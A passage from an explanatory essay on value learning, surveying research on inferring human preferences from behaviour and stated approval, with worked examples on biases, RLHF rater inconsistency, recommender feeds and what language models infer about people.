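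These assumptions can work well in practice. Google Maps used inverse reinforcement learning on 110 million trips to estimate what travellers care about in a route, and improved the quality of its recommendations by 16 to 24 per cent. Route-finding is the sort of task for which Christiano thought a simple model of human error would be enough.

Economists can also assume what people want and infer what they believe. Anderson and colleagues (2025) assumed that professional tennis players serve to win the game, and used this to estimate what the players believe about their own serves. They concluded that distorted beliefs explain much of the poor play. If they had treated the players' preferences as unknown too, they could have explained the same serves by supposing that some players care little about winning.

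Nearly all this work assumes that people are optimising. Rawat and Rust point out that people evidently don't do this perfectly, since AlphaZero can beat any human at chess. They find relatively little research on inferring rewards from people who optimise imperfectly, or on telling whether a poor choice came from bad planning or false beliefs.

Assuming that an agent is rational would not be enough for every purpose. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that an agent always does what it believes is best, and that observers can see how much utility it gets. In the paper's example, an AI chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how well each works for its usual patients. The hospital then wants to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure.

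Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the disease that agree on everything anyone has observed, and the AI might have learned either one. For the new patients, one model gives the first treatment an average score of 0.2 and the second 0.8, while the other gives the first 0.8 and the second 0.4. The AI's past choices narrow down what it might believe, but not enough to rule out either treatment. The same would be true of a doctor, which is a problem for ambitious value learning because it has to work in situations that nobody has faced.

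### Modelling the mistakes

Christiano's easy goal inference problem, like Armstrong and Mindermann's work, gives the AI a complete record of what a person would do. Christiano reached much the same conclusion without the theorems, and explained why he expects an account of people's mistakes to be so hard to write. Human decisions come from a mess of interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction, rather than from a rational agent with some random noise added. A principled answer to what the human brain optimises would most likely be something like reproductive success, which would make using contraception a mistake.

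He doubted that describing how people depart from their goals would be any easier than describing their behaviour completely. He thought progress in cognitive science might produce an answer, but that we were much more likely to learn that the question wasn't well defined.

Researchers use simple models to infer preferences from behaviour. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) lists the three most common. In the first, people choose optimally. In the second, Boltzmann rationality, people are more likely to choose better options, especially when the difference is large. In the third, people maximise causal entropy, which means they behave as randomly as their goals allow. Skalse and Abate consider the real relationship between preferences and behaviour far more complex than any of these models.

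In an essay from the same series as Christiano's, Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans give an example of what can happen when the model of a person is wrong. Someone has nine days to write a paper, and each day she can either relax or work, which lowers her utility by 1. A rational person would write it on the first day or not at all, since she gains nothing by delaying. This person relaxes for eight days and writes the paper on the ninth.

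Steinhardt and Evans gave these choices to two inference programs. The first assumed that she was rational apart from random noise. After six days in which she relaxed, it assigned a very high probability to the paper being worth less to her than the work. An assistant relying on that estimate might have removed the paper from her calendar. When she did finish, the program attributed the whole sequence of choices to noise and returned to roughly its initial estimate. The second program did better because its designers had anticipated procrastination and allowed for the possibility that she discounted the future hyperbolically. It never assigned a high probability to her not caring about the paper.

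A wrong assumption about what someone knows can lead to a wrong conclusion about what they want. If a man walks to a café without knowing that it has already closed, a program that assumes he knew the opening hours will infer that he wanted a walk, not a visit to the café.

Better prediction won't necessarily expose such errors. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does boring work for 99 days to achieve something important on the hundredth. A model in which she enjoys boring work predicts 99 of her 100 days correctly. A model in which she works toward her goal could predict all 100, but with a few small errors in its details it would get fewer than 99 right. A developer who chose between them by accuracy would then pick the first model, which is wrong about what she wants.

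### People seem to manage it

We nonetheless recognise other people's goals easily, even when their actions fail, which is how we know when to help. When a man pushes at a door marked "pull", for example, everyone can see that he wants to get in. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) starts from this ability and presents a program that does something similar. The program models people as planners who think a little way ahead, act and then plan again.

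Armstrong and Mindermann answer that the theorem applies to human observers too. If we agree about the man at the door, we must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observing behaviour. We assume that hardly anybody enjoys pushing at doors for its own sake, and that people often misread signs. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues likewise had to specify what kind of planner their program was observing.

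I think the answer is right, and it is encouraging as well as sceptical because it means usable assumptions exist. But people don't all share them equally. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another, people disagreed about which choices were rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. Even the order of questions can change what people report about their values. Agreement about doors is therefore weak evidence that we would agree about hospital beds. Armstrong's optimistic and pessimistic scenarios differ on how much a machine could learn from a few labelled examples.

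Seeing how a person reaches a decision might reveal preferences that behaviour doesn't. In a poker example from Armstrong and Mindermann, a player with a full house calls. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce her opponent by letting him win, and think, based on his confidence, that he holds the one hand that beats hers. The two reward functions are exact opposites. If we could see whether her decision depended on the cards or on his manner, we would know which she had. In a computer program, we might learn this from the variable names, but the variables in a brain aren't labelled, so we would first have to work out what each pattern of activity represents.

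### Recent work on particular biases

Armstrong and Mindermann hoped that a few assumptions about planners and rewards would be enough to learn the rest from data. Several recent projects begin this work by modelling one kind of irrationality at a time.

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) studies drivers who fail to notice things. In the simplest simulation, a car earns 100 points for reaching its goal and loses 100 for hitting a parked car. On ice it has a 40 per cent chance of sliding sideways. A driver who notices the ice goes round it, while one with a strong tendency to ignore ice drives straight over it. The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases and estimated the strength of those biases from 125 trips per driver. They estimated the tendency to ignore traffic cones more accurately than the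 tendency to ignore parked cars, because parked cars are so dangerous that even a biased driver usually pays attention to them.

The method has to take the rewards as given. A driver who crosses the ice may not have noticed it, or may not mind the risk. Banerjee and colleagues can infer that the driver didn't notice the ice because they already know how bad a crash would be for the driver.

Forgetting raises the same difficulty. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, simulated an agent that sees an object, has to remember it, and must then walk to the matching end of a maze. From fewer than 100 steps, their program could estimate how quickly the agent's memory faded. An assistant could use the estimate to decide whether to give a hint or tell the agent where to go. But the task fixes what the agent wants, and the estimate also relies on the program knowing the maze and the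 general form that forgetting takes, and on the agent acting optimally given its faulty memory.

A third project deals with the comparisons that developers use to train language models. The usual model says that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \operatorname{logistic}\big(\beta\,(r_1 - r_2)\big)$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards and $\beta$ now stands for how reliably the person picks the better answer. If $\beta$ is 0 the probability is one half whatever the rewards are, so the comparison teaches the system nothing. Developers normally use one value of $\beta$ for everybody. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set it separately for each comparison. A language model estimates the probability $D$ that a bias influenced the choice, and then

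$$\beta = \operatorname{logistic}\big(k(\theta - D)\big)$$

For example, with $k = 10$ and $\theta = 0.5$, a choice that is 90 per cent likely to be biased gets a $\beta$ of about 0.02, and one that is 10 per cent likely to be biased gets about 0.98.

They tested this on questions that psychologists use to expose errors in reasoning. In the best-known question, people read that Linda is a former philosophy student who cares about social justice. Most say she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible. In the main experiments, three quarters of the training labels favoured the biased answer. Models trained with the adjustment still chose the unbiased answer more often than models trained without it, and they did no worse on unrelated tasks.

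This result is useful and covers many kinds of bias at once. But Horter and colleagues assume that people have true preferences underneath their biased ones. They also need some correct answers, because they choose $k$ and $\theta$ using examples for which they know the unbiased response, and they use about 20 labelled examples of each bias to find out where the language model has the bias backwards. Probability theory supplies the labels for Linda, but we can't use it to decide whether Ruth's cake is a mistake.

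## Comparing what people do with what they approve of

Martin's second premise is that richer evidence about a person reduces the number of normative assumptions. The AI watches what someone does, which is one channel of evidence, and also asks whether she approves of things that she or the AI has done or might do, which is another.

As with the hospital consultant, the method assumes that a person has the same preferences and beliefs when she acts as when she approves or disapproves, so any gap between what she does and what she approves of must be bias. Martin's example was impatience, since people seem to discount the future more in what they do than in what they say they want. Racial bias may be another, because people can act on it and still disapprove of it.

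### An hour of video

Here is an invented case. Nina spends an hour most evenings watching videos on her phone, and the hour is truly worth 2 to her. With the phone in her hand, temptation adds 5, so she acts as if the hour were worth 7. When the AI asks her about it, she wants to look disciplined, which takes off 1, so she rates the hour at 1. The AI sees only the 7 and the 1:

$$7 = v + b_{\text{act}}, \qquad 1 = v + b_{\text{app}}$$

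Here $v$ is the true value, and the other two unknowns are the biases in her actions and her approval. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the biases differ by 6. Neither channel would have revealed this alone. But the gap doesn't show where the bias is, and all of these explanations fit:

| True value | Bias in actions | Bias in approval | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | −6 | She loves the videos and is embarrassed to admit it |
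| 2 | +5 | −1 | The truth |
| 1 | +6 | 0 | The app has hooked her, and she answers honestly |
| 10 | −3 | −9 | Guilt spoils her choices, and embarrassment her answers |

The AI has two observations and three unknowns. Asking Nina's best friend what Nina says about her evenings would add a third observation, but also a third bias, because Nina may not be frank with her friend either. Ten channels would give ten observations and eleven unknowns. Extra channels can't determine the value without an assumption about the biases, such as that one channel has none.

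A weaker assumption, about only the direction of each bias, still narrows the range of possible values. Temptation probably makes the videos look better than they are, and Nina's wish to look disciplined probably lowers her rating. If the AI assumes both of these but nothing about the size of either bias, the true value must lie between 1 and 7. Taking the midpoint, 4, would also require assuming that the two biases are equally large.

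The subtraction assumes that both scores are on the same scale. If the AI doubled every utility it learned from Nina's actions, the utilities would predict the same actions, just as doubling Bob's numbers still described the same preferences. But the video would then score 14 and the gap would be 13. To put both channels on one scale, someone has to pick at least two outcomes about which Nina is unbiased both when she acts and when she answers.

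### Acting on a range

An AI can sometimes make a reasonable choice without knowing the exact value. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, work out how to do this for sequences of decisions. Their rule is minimax regret. For each policy, find the reward function, among those still possible, under which the policy loses most compared with the best alternative. Then pick the policy for which this largest loss is smallest:

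$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{R \in \mathcal{R}}\ \operatorname{Reg}(\pi, R)$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of reward functions still possible. Nina could call her sister instead of watching videos for an hour, and everyone agrees that the call is worth 3. If the AI chooses the videos and they turn out to be worth only 1, she loses 2. If it chooses the call and the videos would have been worth 7, she loses 4. Under minimax regret, the AI therefore chooses the videos.

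In fact the video is worth 2, so Nina would have been better off by 1 with the call. That loss is within the rule's guarantee that she would lose no more than 2. Maximin, which compares the worst outcomes, would have chosen the call, since its worst outcome is 3 and the video's is 1. Regan and Boutilier consider maximin too cautious in general because it ignores how much someone might miss.

A more worrying problem with using the range this way is that making the app more addictive makes the AI favor the video more. If the app's designers make it more tempting, so that temptation adds 10 instead of 5, Nina's actions give a score of 12 and the range becomes 1 to 12. The AI would now choose the video even over something worth 6, because the video risks a regret of 5 and the alternative risks a regret of 6.

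Regan and Boutilier narrow the range with yes-or-no questions, such as whether a reward is at least 3. People find answering these easier than giving an exact number, and an interviewer can rephrase them as a choice between a sure thing and a gamble. If Nina says the hour isn't worth 3, the range shrinks to between 1 and 3 and the call can't be a mistake. Regan and Boutilier use regret to decide which questions to ask, and found near-optimal policies without specifying the whole reward function.

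But Nina's answer is also a statement of what she approves of, and she may still want to look disciplined. If the hour were truly worth 3.5 and she subtracted her usual 1, she would answer no, and the AI would exclude the true value from its range.

### When both channels share a bias

Nina also buys a famous brand of painkiller, although the chemist's own brand contains the same drug at the same dose. The branded packet is truly worth 2 to her, but years of advertising add 3, both when she shops and when the AI asks her about it. Both channels give 5, so the AI sees no gap between them and concludes that she values the brand at 5.

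Comparing the two channels shows only where they differ, so it can't distinguish a preference from a bias that affects both, no matter how much data they provide. Martin recognised this limit. A third channel would help only if the advertising hadn't affected it too.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Nina may want a quiet hour tonight and also want to become someone who doesn't need one. She acts on one wish and bases her approval on the other. A method that assumes her actions and her approval reflect the same preferences has to treat part of this as a bias, when she might say that she wants two things that conflict.

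### Reward-rational choice

Researchers had already combined many kinds of evidence, but for a different purpose. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats almost anything a person does as a choice that gives evidence about one underlying reward function. To interpret a new kind of evidence, a designer specifies which options the person had and what each option means for the robot's behaviour.

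When someone presses a robot's off switch, for instance, she makes it stay where it is when she could have let it carry on. The robot can infer that she prefers stopping to whatever it was about to do. It can also learn from instructions, physical corrections, or a row of shoes that somebody has bothered to straighten.

Jeon and colleagues assume Boltzmann rationality, so better options are likelier choices. The probability that a person with reward function $r$ makes choice $c$ from a set of options $C$ is

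$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c'))\big)}$$

where $\psi(c)$ is the robot behaviour that the choice stands for and $\beta$ again measures the person's reliability. To combine channels, the robot multiplies the probabilities together. This is valid if the channels are independent once the reward is known, so that nothing except the reward makes them agree.

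The formula allows for random errors but not for systematic ones. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and Nina chooses between the video and the call many times, half the time by acting and half by saying which she approves of. Her actions imply a value of 7 for the video and 3 for the call, so she picks the video about 98 per cent of the time. Her approval implies a value of 1 for the video and 3 for the call, so she picks the video about 12 per cent of the time. The single value for the video that best fits all these choices is about 3.2.

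An AI using this value would wrongly prefer the video. It would also expect her to pick the video about 55 per cent of the time, which is badly wrong for both channels. Collecting more data would only make it more certain of 3.2. Giving one channel a higher $\beta$ would move the estimate towards the value that channel implies, but someone would have to decide which channel should get the higher $\beta$.

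The approach has advantages when the model of the person is roughly right. In simulations, Jeon and colleagues let a robot choose which kind of evidence to ask for. The robot learned most from demonstrations at the beginning, and comparisons became more useful later for fine-tuning. They also warn that if the model of the person is wrong, the robot may learn a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

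### What to do when the sources conflict

Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, start from a conflict like Nina's, in which Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. One learning method assigns a high probability to her preferring toast, and another assigns a high probability to her preferring cake. At least one must be wrong, and multiplying their probabilities can produce a useless result because every possible reward function is very unlikely according to at least one method. Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore want the AI to become less certain when its sources disagree.

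Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), takes the two learned reward functions and simulates someone who follows one of them part of the time and the other the rest of the time. It then finds the single reward function that best explains this mixed behaviour. Repeating this with different mixtures produces a spread of reward functions. They proved that, within their model, following any of these earns at least as much true reward as following the worse of the two originals.

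They tested the method in a simulated kitchen where a robot could turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast, but could not undo any step. One source rewarded only cake and the other only toast. The sensible choice was to make dough, which both foods need, and then wait for more information. Of the seven methods compared, MIRD and a variant of it were the least likely to let a strong reward for toast outweigh a weak one for cake, although they sometimes did nothing.

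In another test, both sources gave pasta a small reward, but one gave a large reward to cake and the other to toast. The robot has to choose between keeping the flour so that it can still make pasta, which is better if both large rewards might be mistakes, and making dough, which is better if it trusts that Alice wants cake or toast. Krasheninnikov and colleagues treat this as a general trade-off. The more an AI relies on what its sources agree about, the less protection it has when both are wrong. This is the painkiller problem again, and the researchers acknowledge that their method may do badly when the sources agree on something undesirable.

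### Choosing a better channel

Some channels are much more useful than others. In *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, Milli (2022) studied Gul and Pesendorfer's economic model of temptation, in which a person first chooses a menu and later picks something from it. A person who feels no temptation has no reason to restrict her menu, so if Nina would rather spend the evening with her phone locked in a drawer, she probably expects to be tempted and doesn't want to give in.

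Milli showed that a model that ignores temptation cannot use the choices someone makes while tempted to recover what they wanted beforehand. Comparisons between menus can recover those earlier preferences. With $n$ possible items, the number of comparisons needed grows roughly as $n^2 \log n$, or as $n \log n$ if an approximate answer is enough.

Here a second channel does what Martin hoped. The method relies on Milli's assumption that people choose their menus rationally and correctly foresee how they will be tempted. A person who overestimates her willpower will leave the phone out, and the AI will misread her. The method also makes the normative assumption, which many people would accept, that what Nina wants in the morning counts for more than what she wants in the evening.

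People click, like and share for many reasons, so Milli proposed that recommender systems rely on one strong signal. When a user asks not to be shown something again, the system treats this as good evidence that the user doesn't value it. The system then learns from such cases how far to trust likes, shares and replies. Milli applied the method to millions of Twitter users. The method requires an assumption about only one signal instead of separate assumptions about all the others, but an error in that signal would affect how the system interprets everything else.

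### Gaps between what people click and what they want

Researchers can use social media to partly test whether what people do differs from what they approve of. Companies rank posts by what people are likely to click, share or linger over, and researchers can ask the same people what they want to see.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, made this comparison with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement algorithm would have shown each person, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked questions about each tweet, including whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

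Overall, people slightly preferred the algorithm's choices to the most recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the most recent ones, by 0.18. Both differences are small. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so for politics, at least, the time people spend is a poor guide to what they say they want.

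The researchers then built a third feed from the tweets each person said they wanted most. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Selecting tweets by approval removed one distortion but may have introduced a bias towards the reader's own side, unless that bias counts as a preference.

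An earlier study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues found the reverse for race and religion. Ranking by engagement showed people more of their own group than ranking by stated preferences did. The assumption that approval reduces favouritism holds for Facebook but not for political Twitter, so the assumption about directions that helped with Nina may need to change between topics.

In the Twitter study, there were only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and the algorithm had picked half of them. With a larger selection, people might have chosen polite tweets from the other side. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, they greatly reduced hostility without showing people more of their own side.

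Even measuring a gap between what people do and what they say they want can involve judging which of the two is wrong. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts. They then divided ten coins between the posts to show how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. The researchers counted a gap when someone interacted with low-quality news but gave that kind of content one coin or none. A participant who ignored serious reporting and then gave it five coins would not count unless she also interacted with low-quality news.

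How people express their approval also matters. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants described what they wanted in an interview and others used a structured manual method. Only the interview produced feeds that people reliably preferred to the baseline. After the interview, 48 per cent preferred the new feed, 29 per cent preferred the baseline and 23 per cent had no preference. With the manual method, 33 per cent preferred the new feed and 28 per cent preferred the baseline, a difference that was not statistically significant.

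### The same question asked twice

A difference between what people do and what they approve of means little if measuring either one again gives a different result each time. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined two datasets of human ratings for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training language models on people's judgements. One person rated the same exchange, in which a user says hello and the AI offers to help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

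In one dataset, the researchers found 44 cases in which a person's scores for exactly the same exchange differed by 15 points or more. They attributed 25 of these to people having no real opinion and 14 to people forming a preference on the spot. For example, one person gave the AI's neutral reply about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, and may have found it balanced one time and evasive the other. The researchers selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the cases illustrate inconsistency but don't show how common it is.

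The other dataset is more informative about that. In it, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were, and their scores for differently worded versions of the same request differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version.

These errors don't cancel out. More consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, and removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the inconsistencies remained among people who passed attention checks, which suggests that carelessness doesn't fully explain them. They leave open whether removing the least consistent raters would produce better models.

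If Nina's rating of her hour of video moves by 5 points from one week to the next, a 6-point gap between what she does and what she approves of could be mostly chance. Asking her again would show how much her ratings vary, but it wouldn't reveal a consistent misunderstanding, such as one person always taking "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean comforting.

### How the question changes the answer

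Researchers can also change people's answers without changing what those people are trying to achieve. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught participants a delivery game in which a vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Participants then compared short stretches of driving.

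Two people who both want the highest final score can reasonably disagree about which of two partial routes is better. Suppose a vehicle is ten moves from its destination, with only two coins nearby. Each move loses a point and each coin adds one. One route takes three moves to collect both coins and ends thirteen moves from the destination. The other goes straight towards the destination for three moves. The coin route has scored −1 so far and the direct route −3, so someone who adds up the points prefers the coin route. Someone who judges the quality of the driving prefers the direct route, because the detour adds six moves to the trip and the coins add only two points.

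When the researchers displayed the points or a measure of decision quality beside each path, people's preferences moved towards whichever they saw, with about 40 people per group. Training people to use one method also shifted their preferences towards it, with ten people per group. But when people were trained to add up points, the AI learned a worse reward function from their answers, even though those answers fitted the model better.

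Changing only the question had smaller effects. One group of nine saw "Which path do you prefer?" and another saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" The second wording moved people towards adding up points. Asking which path reflected better decision-making produced no significant change. In a version of the game with random teleporting tunnels, neither new wording significantly moved people towards the method it was meant to encourage, but one significantly moved them towards a different one.

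A designer could use these results to make approval easier to interpret, by training people to answer the way the AI assumes they will. But two assistants serving the same person could record different preferences because their designers phrased a question differently. Comparing her approval with her actions would then reveal a bias that came from the questionnaire.

The answer format also matters. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) compares six interfaces, including a choice between two buttons, sliders and several kinds of ranking.

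One of that study's ranking interfaces doesn't allow ties, so a person who is indifferent between two options has to invent a preference. Two of the interfaces space the options automatically, so they record the order of a person's preferences but not their strength, and ambitious value learning requires both.

### What people believe about the AI

Martin's method assumes that a person's beliefs stay the same between acting and approving. That is doubtful when the person is approving of something an AI does. For example, a good driver might happily take a narrow cliff road herself but not want a clumsy self-driving car to take it, because her beliefs about who is driving have changed even though her preferences haven't.

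In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested whether such beliefs affect people's answers. Some participants first watched a simulated car drive safely, others watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Each pair showed a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal.

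After exclusions, each group had 46 people. Those who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the safe car did (p = 0.015). The effect was small, neither group differed significantly from the control group, and the analysis used only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence. The evidence is modest, but it points to a problem that better labels for biases wouldn't fix. An AI that compared these people's own driving with their approval of the car's driving could mistake a reasonable belief about the car for a bias.

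### How far the number of assumptions falls

If the AI sees only Nina's actions, it needs to know how much temptation adds. If it also sees what she approves of, it needs to know only the direction of each bias, which is easier to agree on. But it then has to assume that her wants and beliefs stay the same, that both scores use the same scale, and that her actions and approval share no bias.

The method also ignores biases that affect both scores, which is its weakest point in terms of robustness. If advertising adds 3 to both of Nina's scores for the video, they become 10 and 4, and the AI puts the true value between 4 and 10. The real value, 2, is outside that range, and the AI could not detect the mistake from the data.

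More practically, Martin hoped that an AI with two channels would need fewer labelled examples of bias. This is plausible, because people could start by labelling the cases where the channels disagree. But none of these studies measured the reduction. A test on simulated people would also have to vary how much bias their actions and approval share.

The labels would still come from people. *Normative assumptions* points out that asking people to mark which statements are lies or biased is still asking people, only now about the statements. If Nina labels her own evenings, her wish to look disciplined may affect the labels too. If someone else labels them, the AI learns what that person thinks Nina should want.

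## Whether human writing and language models can supply the missing assumptions

Nobody can label every lapse in Nina's life, let alone in everyone's. A few labels would be enough if an AI could work out the rest, and people have already written a great deal about what they want and the mistakes they make. *Learning human preferences* (Stuart Armstrong, 2020), the post Martin was replying to, sets out an optimistic and a pessimistic view of whether an AI could use that writing.

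### Armstrong's two scenarios

In the optimistic scenario, people label a few examples for the AI. They might tell it that people are at least weakly rational, or that anchoring (when an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay) is a bias. From these labels the AI forms rough categories of preference, belief and bias that are good enough for it to start understanding psychology papers, Wikipedia and novels. It then learns far more from those texts than it did from the labels.

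Without the labels, all this writing is just more behaviour. One of the simplest explanations for everything people have written is that they are always rational and write whatever serves their purposes. On that view, a diary entry about weak willpower is no more reliable than a campaign promise. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem therefore applies to Ruth's diary as much as to her cake, and it would still apply if the AI knew the policy of every person alive.

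In the pessimistic scenario, the AI's categories fit the labelled examples but mix up preferences, beliefs and biases everywhere else. People can correct it with more labels, but each batch only slightly widens the range of cases it handles before it makes large mistakes again. Armstrong takes this scenario seriously partly because the brain often reuses mechanisms for different purposes. The moral preference for purity, for example, reuses part of the emotion of disgust. So some biases may have more in common with preferences than with other biases.

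A more intelligent AI wouldn't solve this problem. Even an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power will sort pictures wrongly if people label them wrongly, or if the labelled examples don't cover the ambiguous cases.

An AI may also need to know what preferences and biases are before it can learn anything from the books that were supposed to teach it this. Armstrong illustrates this circularity with a quotation that a website attributes to Herodotus, according to which civil strife is as much worse than a united war effort as war is than peace. Before treating the quotation as evidence of what people want, a sensible reader would ask whether it is genuine, what Herodotus had lived through and how war has changed since. Asking those questions already requires knowing what preferences and biases are.

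*Toy model of preference bias and extra information* similarly argues that single facts help us work out what someone wants only because we bring assumptions to them, such as that "sour" has negative connotations and "savoury" doesn't.

### Why anchoring resembles taste

In the three chocolate cases from *Three anchorings*, the price changes because of an irrelevant number, the taste and the seller's rudeness, respectively. Almost everyone would call the effect of the number a bias and the effect of the taste a preference, but they might well disagree about the effect of the rudeness.

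*Anchoring vs Taste* presents a small model of this, in which a woman values a chocolate bar at either £1 or £3. Her behaviour has the same form in two situations. In one, her valuation depends on whether she has just watched a film in which someone buys chocolate for a penny or for £100. In the other, it depends on whether the bar contains nuts.

To distinguish a bias from a preference, the model includes two parts of her mind. One part describes the choice, and the other uses that description to set a price. The description mentions the nuts but not the film, which affects the price by another route. If we add the normative assumption that only what is in the description can express a preference, then the effect of the film is a bias and the effect of the nuts is probably a preference.

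A second woman could have the opposite wiring, so that the description includes the film and leaves out the nuts. She pays the same prices as the first woman, but the same assumption makes the film a matter of preference and the nuts a bias. The post accepts this conclusion but adds that she wouldn't be human. Our confidence that anchoring is a bias depends on what we believe about human minds, so the AI needs a source for those beliefs.

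In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong proposes getting the missing assumptions from people, who already make similar assumptions whenever they interpret one another. He therefore calls value learning "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". A critic in the comments replied that finding out how people infer preferences is no easier than finding out their preferences, because the same theorem applies to both. Armstrong agreed that it was no easier but didn't think either task was insoluble. The advantage of learning how people infer preferences is that an AI would have to do it only once, and could then use the same assumptions on everybody.

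The critic also objected that people can misread one another, and rejected any AI that would treat someone as holding certain values merely because the critic currently thinks they do. I find this the more serious objection, because an AI that perfectly copied how we judge each other would copy our misjudgements too.

### What language models picked up

Developers train language models on a large share of all this writing and then correct them with human feedback, so the models are a partial test of the optimistic scenario. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) gave several models from 2024 two kinds of task. In one, the model saw which set of objects someone had chosen and had to infer what that person liked. Across 47 such cases, the inferences of OpenAI's GPT-4o correlated almost perfectly (0.97) with people's, so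 it had learned how we interpret each other's choices without anyone writing down the rules.

In the other task, the models predicted people's choices between gambles, using nearly 10,000 problems. A fully rational player in this sense always takes the gamble with the higher average payout. People's actual choices had a correlation of 0.48 with that rule, while GPT-4o's predictions of those choices had a correlation of 0.94 with it when the model reasoned step by step. Its predictions were closer to human choices when the researchers asked it about monkeys.

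Psychologists have found that people expect others to be more rational than they are. Liu and colleagues explain both results by suggesting that the models have learned the same assumption. An AI that interpreted Ruth this way would conclude that she eats cake because she wants it, and most of her friends might agree, whether or not that is true.

Language models sometimes fail even to interpret behavior the way a human would. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) tested whether they could infer which food an agent liked from its movements when a Japanese restaurant was closed. The correct answer was Japanese, but language models alone didn't settle on it. A system that combined a language model with an explicit calculation of how likely each action was under each possible preference found the correct answer.

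Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave several families of models experiments that psychologists and economists had designed to expose human biases. The more advanced models answered more like people on questions about preferences, but often gave the rational answer on questions about beliefs. This is close to the division a value learner needs, because only beliefs have a correct answer to check against. However, the models were answering for themselves, not judging anyone else's answers. Some biases also show up in preferences, and a model that imitates people's preferences will imitate those biases too.

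Human feedback can add biases of its own. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes experiments in which a chatbot showed a strong omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting more severely than the same harm from doing nothing. Its answers also depended on whether "yes" or "no" meant acting. The same model showed neither bias before its chatbot training. The researcher Maier blames that training, which rewarded what the company and its users considered good behaviour in a chatbot.

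Human writing also mixes accounts of what people do with accounts of what they ought to do. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested how two small models traded off money now against money later, including when they answered as someone addicted to heroin. The smaller model became more impulsive. The larger one became less impulsive when it reasoned step by step, apparently because it drew on stories of recovery rather than on how active users behave. Its answers are a poor prediction of what active users would choose. Some people would say the recovery stories are closer to what users really want, but nothing suggests that the model was distinguishing what users want from what they do.

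None of these experiments quite tests Armstrong's proposal. Testing it would mean giving a model a few labelled biases and checking whether it can sort new kinds of habit in a way that people accept.

### Preferences that nobody had published

A model may do well on a famous experiment simply because its training data included the results. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) avoided this by using a survey whose results were not yet public. They wrote short stories of whole lives, varied details such as income and age at death, and asked roughly 3,000 Americans which of two lives they would prefer for themselves. They then asked GPT-5.4 the same question.

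GPT-5.4's answers predicted a randomly chosen person's choice between two lives better than another person's answers did. They correlated with the person's choice at 0.33 when the model answered directly and 0.36 when it reasoned first, compared with 0.22 between two people. This is partly because people are inconsistent. When they saw the same pair of lives again four weeks later, they made the same choice only 74 per cent of the time. After allowing for such noise, the researchers estimated that the model picks the life most people truly prefer in 86 per cent of pairs when it answers directly and 92 per cent when it reasons first, though both estimates have wide margins of error.

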